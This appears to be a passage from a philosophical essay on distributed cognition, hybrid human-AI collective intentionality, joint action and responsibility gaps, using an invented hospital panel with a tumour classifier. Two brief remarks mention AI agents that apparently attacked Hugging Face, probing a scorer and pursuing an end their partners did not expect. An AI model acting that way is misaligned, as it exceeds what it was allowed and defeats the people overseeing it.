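In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Edwin Hutchins treated an airliner's pilots and instruments as one system and studied how it represents and passes on information during a memory task. The lowest safe speed for a plane that is about to land depends on its weight and wing settings. Instead of memorising the speeds, a crew can look them up and set markers on the speed dial, so that a pilot can see whether the needle has reached a marker. Hutchins concluded that the cognitive properties of such a system can be very different from those of the people in it.

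This approach is called *distributed cognition*. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh explain that something belongs to a cognitive process because of its functional relations to the other parts, wherever it is located. The markers on the dial are part of how the cockpit remembers, although they are about speeds only in the derived sense, because crews decided what they stand for. We can accept this without supposing that the cockpit itself has desires.

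In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) review research on how groups solve problems and remember things, and argue that groups can have some of the cognitive capacities we usually attribute to individuals. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, replies that when we say a group solved a problem, we imply only that several agents brought about the solution, not that the group was a further agent, even if no member could have solved it alone. Similarly, when four people lift a piano that none of them could lift alone, the only agents lifting it are those four people.

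Ludwig's point also applies to the radiologist and her classifier. In the invented example, they found 87 tumours together, and neither would have found more than 85 alone. We can explain the result by what she did and what the program did. However, Ludwig criticises one kind of argument for group cognition, and there may be better ones.

### Hybrid collective intentionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) defines collective intentionality as "the power of minds to be jointly directed" at things such as objects and goals. On this definition, a device without a mind can't have collective intentionality. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2021), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, argue that devices can still help determine what a group believes and wants. By "hybrid" they mean that the group includes both people and devices. The two don't have to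 merge physically, whereas in Verbeek's hybrid intentionality they do.

Brouwer and colleagues are interested in corporate attitudes, which they distinguish from aggregate and common ones, following Christian List. If most of a hospital's doctors distrust the classifier, distrust is their *aggregate* attitude. If they all distrust it, all believe that the others do, and so on, it is a *common* attitude. A *corporate* attitude belongs to the group as an agent, as when a hospital wants to open a second clinic.

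List and Philip Pettit think a group agent's attitudes depend entirely on what its members contribute. Brouwer and colleagues use an example from Brian Epstein against this view. The board of a transport authority in Massachusetts can raise fares only while it is in session, and a session begins only when an official who isn't on the board bangs a gavel. If he forgets, the members may all agree to raise fares and wrongly believe they have done so. Someone could reply that the official counts as a member, but then the authority can't decide for itself who sits on its board.

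An electricity company, for example, may keep its customers' balances only in an automated system. If the company believes that a customer owes £40, it does so because of the state of that system, since there may be no employee who has ever heard of her.

Brouwer and colleagues use a version of interpretationism from David Lewis and Robbie Williams to explain which states count. They imagine an ideal interpreter who knows every physical fact about a group and its surroundings. The group's real beliefs and desires are those in the interpreter's best theory of it. Other things being equal, a theory is better if it makes the group's actions more reasonable given its evidence. The imaginary interpreter is a way of stating what a group's attitudes depend on, so nobody has to carry out the interpretation.

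With a person, we know roughly what counts as evidence and what counts as an action. Groups differ so much that the interpreter has to work this out for each one. Brouwer and colleagues imagine Karl, who buys planes for an airline and has strong opinions about breakfast cereal. Those opinions aren't part of the airline's evidence, because nothing in how the airline works would let them affect what it does. A rain sensor probably has no opinions, but if a taxi firm uses it to adjust prices, its signal is part of the firm's evidence.

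Their main example is airport security. We can set out the interpretation like this:

1. A passenger sets off an alarm, and an automatic door closes in front of him.
2. The interpreter tries treating the alarm as evidence that he may be armed, and the closing of the door as something that airport security does.
3. The interpreter can then attribute to airport security a belief that he may be armed and a desire to keep weapons off planes. Closing the door is reasonable in the light of both.
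4. If the interpreter had treated the guards' opinions about football as the evidence, closing the door would have made no sense. That interpretation is therefore worse.

The interpreter chooses the evidence, actions, beliefs and desires together, so as to get the best overall result.

On this theory, neither the alarm nor the door needs any attitudes, whereas composite intentionality requires a directedness that belongs to the technology. Brouwer and colleagues attribute intentionality to the whole and leave open whether the devices have any, so they can accept van de Poel's objection to Verbeek.

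But their result depends on a deliberately undemanding idea of an agent as anything that responds to evidence more or less rationally, given its aims. Such an agent needn't be conscious or free, and they invite readers who expect more of an agent to use a different word. Anyone who denied that a programmer could give the classifier beliefs by adding 16 routines for reporting *p* will probably not be persuaded by a larger system that passes the same sort of test.

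The theory also presupposes some content. The interpreter has to treat the alarm as evidence *that* the passenger may be armed, and Brouwer and colleagues leave it to Williams to explain where such content comes from. His explanation, like Millikan's, appeals to functions. Brouwer and colleagues therefore explain how a group's beliefs depend on its evidence and actions, but not how anything comes to be about something.

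They also think that a collective agent needn't include people. They imagine Starbucks gradually replacing its managers and baristas with software and robots while behaving as before. They see no reason to stop saying that Starbucks wants to expand, and they think it is still a collective agent as long as some of the new parts are agents.

The same reasoning applies to whether the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had a joint intention. An interpreter would ask whether a single group goal explains their behaviour better than separate individual goals. If each agent was trying to find out about the scorer and used whatever the others had discovered, separate goals might be enough. If some agents did work that made sense only as part of a shared plan, the case for a group goal would be stronger.

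### A panel that contradicts itself

Suppose a hospital sets up a panel to decide whether to treat patients with a risky drug. The panel treats only if the lesion is malignant and the patient is fit. It consists of two doctors and a new version of the classifier, which also judges from medical records whether a patient is fit. They vote as follows:

| | Is the lesion malignant? | Is the patient fit? | Should the panel treat? |
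|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes are inconsistent, even though each voter's are consistent. Two of the three vote that the lesion is malignant, and two vote that the patient is fit, so by its own rule the panel should treat, but two vote against treatment.

Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*, and the theory of judgment aggregation studies ways of avoiding it. *Sociomaterial Agency Beyond Group Agency* (Ferrario, 2017) proposes applying that theory to groups of people and artificial entities. If the panel voted only on the two premises and drew the conclusion from them, it would treat the patient, although only Doctor A thinks it should. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would refuse treatment, but it couldn't give her a reason that most members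 accept, because most think the lesion is malignant and most think she is fit.

The panel's decision therefore depends on the procedure and on how its members voted on each question, not simply on what most of them think about treatment. It depends on the classifier as well as the doctors. If the panel votes on the premises and the classifier changes its second answer to "no", the panel will refuse to treat, even though both doctors vote as before. This supports the claim that a device can help to determine a group's judgment.

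The example doesn't show that the classifier believes anything, because two coin tosses, one for each question, could have produced the same votes and the same contradiction. It also doesn't show that the panel has a belief beyond the votes, since a spreadsheet could apply either procedure. Nor does it refute List and Pettit, who could count the classifier as a member that contributes votes.

We would have better evidence of group attitudes if the panel kept to its judgments over time. Suppose it records on Monday that the lesion is malignant and the patient is fit, and on Wednesday decides to treat her because of that record. We can explain the decision by what the panel concluded earlier, not by what most of its members think about treatment.

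Ludwig could still reply that each doctor intends to follow the record, so we don't need to say that the panel has beliefs of its own. This seems right for such a small panel. Attributing beliefs to the group explains more in a case like the electricity company's, where no employee has any view about the customer.

### Three criteria for a hybrid agent

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) tries to say when people and AI systems form a genuine collective agent. It proposes three criteria:

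- *Goal alignment*: the parts work towards the same goals. The AI system needn't understand or value these goals, but people have to specify them and make sure that it follows them reliably.
- *Functional complementarity*: each part contributes something the others lack. A doctor may understand a patient's circumstances, for example, while a program can find patterns in thousands of images.
- *Stable interactivity*: the parts keep adjusting to one another, and go on doing so when conditions change or something goes wrong.

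The paper also distinguishes two degrees of integration. In *weak equivalence*, a person and an AI system work in parallel and together produce results comparable to those of a system that isn't a mixture. In *strong equivalence*, continuous two-way feedback joins their processes into one. According to the paper, only a strongly equivalent system is a collective agent with an intentionality that isn't just the sum of its parts.

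The panel of two doctors and a classifier would fail this test. Its members may have the same goal and complementary abilities, but they vote separately, and nothing the doctors do changes the program. A panel whose classifier adjusted its parameters every night using the doctors' corrections would come closer to passing.

The paper isn't clear about whether any diagnostic system achieves strong equivalence. At one point it says a program may match doctors' recommendations but lack strong equivalence because it can't understand a patient's emotions or ethical dilemmas. Later it presents a radiologist and an AI system that adapt to each other as an example of the integration it describes. If strong equivalence depends only on feedback, a failure to understand emotions shouldn't rule it out, but if it requires such understanding, meeting the three criteria doesn't guarantee it.

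One objection the paper considers is *cognitive bloat*. Suppose a scholar writes an article with constant help from Google and Wikipedia, which contribute a great deal to her reasoning. If that were enough to make them part of her mind, her mind would temporarily include their servers, which the paper calls absurd. The objection also applies to groups, because a hospital panel relies on search engines, telephones and electricity too.

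*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that a component's contribution can be *instrumental* or *constitutive*. It is constitutive only if the component is inseparable from the way the system processes information and indispensable to what the system can do. But electricity is indispensable to the hospital's computers, and nobody considers it a member of the panel. The hospital can also keep working with its classifier switched off, so requiring inseparability seems to exclude the systems that the paper wants to include. A footnote adds that constitutive contributions help construct meaning within shared norms. This requirement would exclude electricity, but critics doubt that an AI system can meet it.

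Another objection is that genuine collaboration requires mutual understanding. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer described understanding as a "fusion of horizons", in which people with different experiences change each other's views. Critics say that a program can calculate an offender's risk of committing another crime but can't grasp what his remorse means. The paper answers that judges also rely on inference and rules of thumb, and that unconscious bias often influences them. More importantly, it argues that collective agency requires partners to respond to each other reliably, which they can do without sharing any experience. For example, a radiologist learns when to trust a program's confidence levels, and the program improves with feedback.

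This is a good account of coordination, but it makes collective agency too easy to achieve. For example, a woman and a thermostat that learns her habits both work towards a comfortable house. The thermostat can measure the temperature all night, while she knows when guests are coming. She learns how far to turn the dial, and it learns when she gets up. They seem to satisfy all three criteria, with feedback in both directions, but it would be strange to say that the pair has an intentionality of its own. The paper could answer that their integration isn't deep enough, but it admits that measuring strong equivalence accurately is still a problem.

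Its flood rescue example is no more decisive. Human operators and autonomous drones must choose between evacuating people and dealing with a fire. The AI system departs from its preset protocol and prioritizes evacuation, which the paper treats as a sign of genuine agency. But a faulty drone might depart from its protocol in the same way. We would call the AI system's departure a good adaptation rather than a malfunction because it served the rescuers' goal. To show that the goal also belonged to the system as a whole, we would need to know how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

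### Doing something together

People and machines might act jointly without forming a group that has its own beliefs. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby think that some interactions with AI systems are more than tool use but less than full cooperation between adults.

Strasser and Wilby argue against two philosophers who set higher standards. Donald Davidson held that beliefs and desires come only in large, coherent sets. For example, you can't intend to pour coffee unless you also believe that coffee is a liquid and that you can pour liquids. Strasser and Wilby reply that young children and some animals seem to act jointly without such a rich set of beliefs, and that Davidson's all-or-nothing view leaves no room for children to develop gradually. Searle held that intentionality depends on biology. They reply that living things may be only one kind of agent. Their reply to Davidson is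 better because it uses actual cases, but the fact that children can cooperate doesn't show that something without any experience could.

Strasser and Wilby propose a *minimal* and *asymmetric* kind of joint action, in which the machine has to meet weaker conditions than the person. Bratman thinks people truly collaborate only if each intends the end. Two cooks who make hollandaise sauce together aren't collaborating in this sense if one is doing it at gunpoint. Strasser and Wilby accept that no existing AI system clearly intends an end. They think the machine may be very good at choosing means but can't evaluate or reconsider the end, which its designers or users set.

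They therefore recommend an *AI-stance*, between Dennett's design stance and intentional stance, in which we treat an AI partner as fully rational about means, within the area it was designed for, but as having nothing to contribute about ends. Someone who asks a navigation program for the quickest way to her mother's house can leave the route to the program, but the program can't help her decide whether to visit.

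The navigation program also shows a weakness in the proposal. If the person supplies the end and the machine only finds the means, it's hard to see why this isn't tool use. Strasser and Wilby answer that some AI systems learn, act with some autonomy and respond to social cues. These abilities distinguish them from a hammer, but none is a reason to say that the machine and the person are doing something *together*. A better reason would be that the machine adjusts its part to hers for the sake of the result. If a robot carrying a sofa with her lowered its end when she stumbled, and waited until she had recovered, that would be a good candidate for acting together.

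The AI-stance can also mislead people about ends. An AI system that can't judge whether an end is worthwhile may still pursue a different end from the one its partner expects, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did. People who work with such systems therefore can't take the end for granted.

### Whom can we ask why?

Dennett set a higher standard for IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In a passage Strasser and Wilby quote, he says it would "cease to be merely a tool and become a colleague" once it could fully take part in giving and evaluating reasons. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, think AI systems can't do this.

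The argument starts from Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. A man who draws a robot by hand can explain why he shaded its arm in a certain way. If an AI tool did the shading, he may only be able to say that this is how it came out. A technical explanation of the program wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't connect the shading with anything he was trying to do.

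Members of a human group can't always fully explain their actions either. Zhang and Varshney use Ben Laurence's idea of *epistemic deferment*, which means relying on another member of the group to know the reason. For example, a sailor may haul on a rope during a storm without knowing the captain's plan. If we ask him why, he can refer us to the captain. His action is still intentional and still part of what the crew is doing.

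Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can defer to an AI system in this way. They follow Sebastian Rödl, who thinks that in joint action each person understands her own part and is also aware that the others understand what they are doing together. A playwright and an actor can have this awareness of each other, but a playwright and a program that recites his lines can't. We can summarise their argument as follows:

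1. Joint action requires partners who recognise each other as conscious participants.
2. AI systems aren't conscious.
3. Therefore people can't act jointly with AI systems, however well the systems imitate a partner.

Rödl's requirement may be too strict. A toddler who helps her father stack bricks seems to be doing something with him, although she may have little idea of what he understands. Zhang and Varshney could reply that the toddler is at least conscious, but then consciousness becomes the requirement, and they need a separate argument for it. They also state that AI systems lack consciousness, yet their suggestions for future research treat the nature of AI "consciousness" as unresolved.

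Their argument about reasons is stronger than their argument about consciousness. Suppose the patient asks the panel why it thinks she is fit. Doctor A can give her own reasons, but Doctor B disagreed, and the classifier cast the deciding vote. If nobody knows why the classifier voted as it did, there is no one to refer the question to, whereas the sailor could refer it to the captain. A chatbot could give an explanation if asked, but it might not be the true one.

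A partial solution, which doesn't require the program to be conscious, is to keep someone in the group who can explain why a decision was made. The hospital could let the classifier vote only if a doctor has examined its grounds and is willing to defend the result. Zhang and Varshney similarly recommend that people learn to do every step of a task before they automate it, and quote a proposal that there should always be an easy way to appeal an AI system's decision to a person.

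### The responsibility gap and the rescue rope

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. As machines become more complex and autonomous, people intervene less, so it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible for the results. Redaelli's intentionality gap is the separate difficulty of tracing a system's behaviour back to what people intended.

In an example Redaelli borrows from F. Allan Hanson, rescuers use a rope to save a child who has fallen into a well. The rope is only *causally* responsible for the rescue, while the rescuers are morally responsible. Redaelli thinks this division is harder to make when a machine carries out tasks by itself and changes its behaviour in situations nobody foresaw.

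Suppose the rescuers send down a robot instead. It chooses its own route and grip, and it drops the child. We may have to examine the work of its programmers, manufacturer and operators, and ask who approved it for use in wells. That is harder than inspecting a rope, but the difficulty doesn't show that the robot is more than causally responsible. A rope that broke because of a hidden flaw in its fibres could lead to an equally long inquiry.

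Redaelli connects such cases with the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that we can't easily tell who is responsible. Several people may be at fault, and better records would help us identify them. A responsibility gap is different because we may know exactly what everyone did and still find that nobody had enough knowledge or control to be at fault, so better records wouldn't close it.

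Redaelli discusses *meaningful human control*, a proposal to ensure that a person has enough information and time to intervene. He thinks it raises serious technical and theoretical difficulties and conflicts with the trend towards automation. Strasser and Wilby point out that human reactions may be too slow for effective intervention. But a hospital panel has days to decide, so for many systems the difficulty is cost rather than speed.

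Redaelli proposes *composite responsibility*, which has three elements. First, we should consider everyone and everything that contributed, including organisations and technologies. Second, we should see responsibility as shared, so that everyone who develops or uses AI has ethical commitments. Third, we should include interactions between machines, which can cause harm without any person taking part at the time, and trace them back to the people who programmed, produced and used the machines.

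Redaelli doesn't want to hold machines morally or legally responsible, but he says they help to form human responsibility. When a program makes biased predictions about which offenders will commit further crimes, for instance, he holds people solely responsible for choosing its training data. This is sensible, but it makes "composite" a confusing name, because the set of causes is composite while the responsibility is human and shared among people. Redaelli blurs this distinction when he also favours the view that responsibility falls on the association of human and machine as a whole.

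### Does sharing intentionality let people escape blame?

Critics worry that if we say machines share in the intentionality of an action, their makers and users will find it easier to avoid blame. The reasoning they fear is this:

1. A person and a machine share the intentionality of an action.
2. A person is responsible for an action only in proportion to her share of its intentionality.
3. Therefore she isn't fully responsible for the action.

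Redaelli replies that designers can anticipate the effects of their technologies to some extent, and that users have a duty to use them properly. This is a good reason to hold both responsible, but a simpler reply is that the second step is false, because sharing an intention doesn't divide responsibility for it. If two burglars plan and carry out a robbery together, neither can claim to be only half responsible because the other intended it too. Sharing intentions with a person doesn't reduce responsibility, so sharing directedness with a scanner certainly doesn't.

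A lack of knowledge or control can reduce responsibility. Strasser and Wilby suggest that a person who can't predict what her AI partner will do might deserve a smaller share of it. That is sometimes right, depending on why she can't predict it. A doctor who relies on a well-tested program may have a good excuse when it fails. But a hospital that installed a program without testing it can't use its ignorance as an excuse, because it should have found out.

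The worry has some basis, since the way we describe an AI system affects whom people blame. But this effect isn't evidence that the person and the machine share no intentionality.

Responsibility doesn't always follow intentionality. People are often responsible for things they didn't intend. A doctor who forgets to read a patient's notes doesn't intend the resulting harm, but we blame her because she ought to have read them. An agent can also intend something without being responsible for it. A dog may steal a sausage on purpose, but we don't expect it to justify itself. So an AI system that intends an outcome in Ward and colleagues' sense may still not be responsible for it.

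Moral responsibility still requires intentionality. To answer for a death, someone has to understand what happened, give reasons and respond to criticism, and nobody can do this without thoughts about the world. But whoever is responsible needn't have intended the harm, and we can't identify them just by listing everything that contributed intentionality to the result.

Suppose the panel votes on the premises and treats the patient, and she dies because she wasn't fit. We can ask who should answer for what without deciding whether the classifier or the panel has beliefs:

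| Who | What we should ask |
|---|---|
| Doctor A | Would a careful examination have shown that the patient wasn't fit? |
| Doctor B | Did she explain her objection to the others before they treated the patient? |
| The developers | Did they test the program on patients like this one and report its weaknesses? |
| The hospital | Why did it give the program an equal vote, and could the doctors overrule it? |

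If everyone has a good answer, nobody is to blame for the death. We wouldn't need to fill that gap by blaming the program, since people also die in accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The hospital can still owe the family compensation, because liability doesn't have to depend on fault. Strasser and Wilby raise the idea of equipping artificial systems with liability insurance. That could help the family too, but somebody would have to pay the premiums, and insuring a system wouldn't make it blameworthy any more than insuring a car makes the car to blame for a crash.

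The hospital can owe compensation as an organisation, in addition to whatever its staff owe. It remains liable even if it replaces the classifier and both doctors the next day. Brouwer and colleagues' theory helps to explain why it would be the same hospital. They adopt Kit Fine's view that a thing that can change its parts has a principle that determines what its parts are and how they are arranged at each moment. For a group agent, they think, the right principle is largely the one that makes its behaviour most rational over time. A bowling team survives the replacement of a player if it goes on playing matches and adding up its scores as before. Similarly, a hospital survives a change of software if it keeps its patients, debts and plans.

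Sometimes the fault lies in how people and a program work together. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* describes a hiring committee whose AI system gives lower scores to applicants from certain groups because of bias in its training data. The members come to trust the scores and stop checking them, and the committee discriminates more than it would have without the system. The paper concludes that the committee should redesign the whole process instead of correcting only the program. It could, for example, have members assess each application before they see its score. The members may not have intended to discriminate, but they are responsible for checking the scores, and whoever designed the process is responsible for making sure they can.
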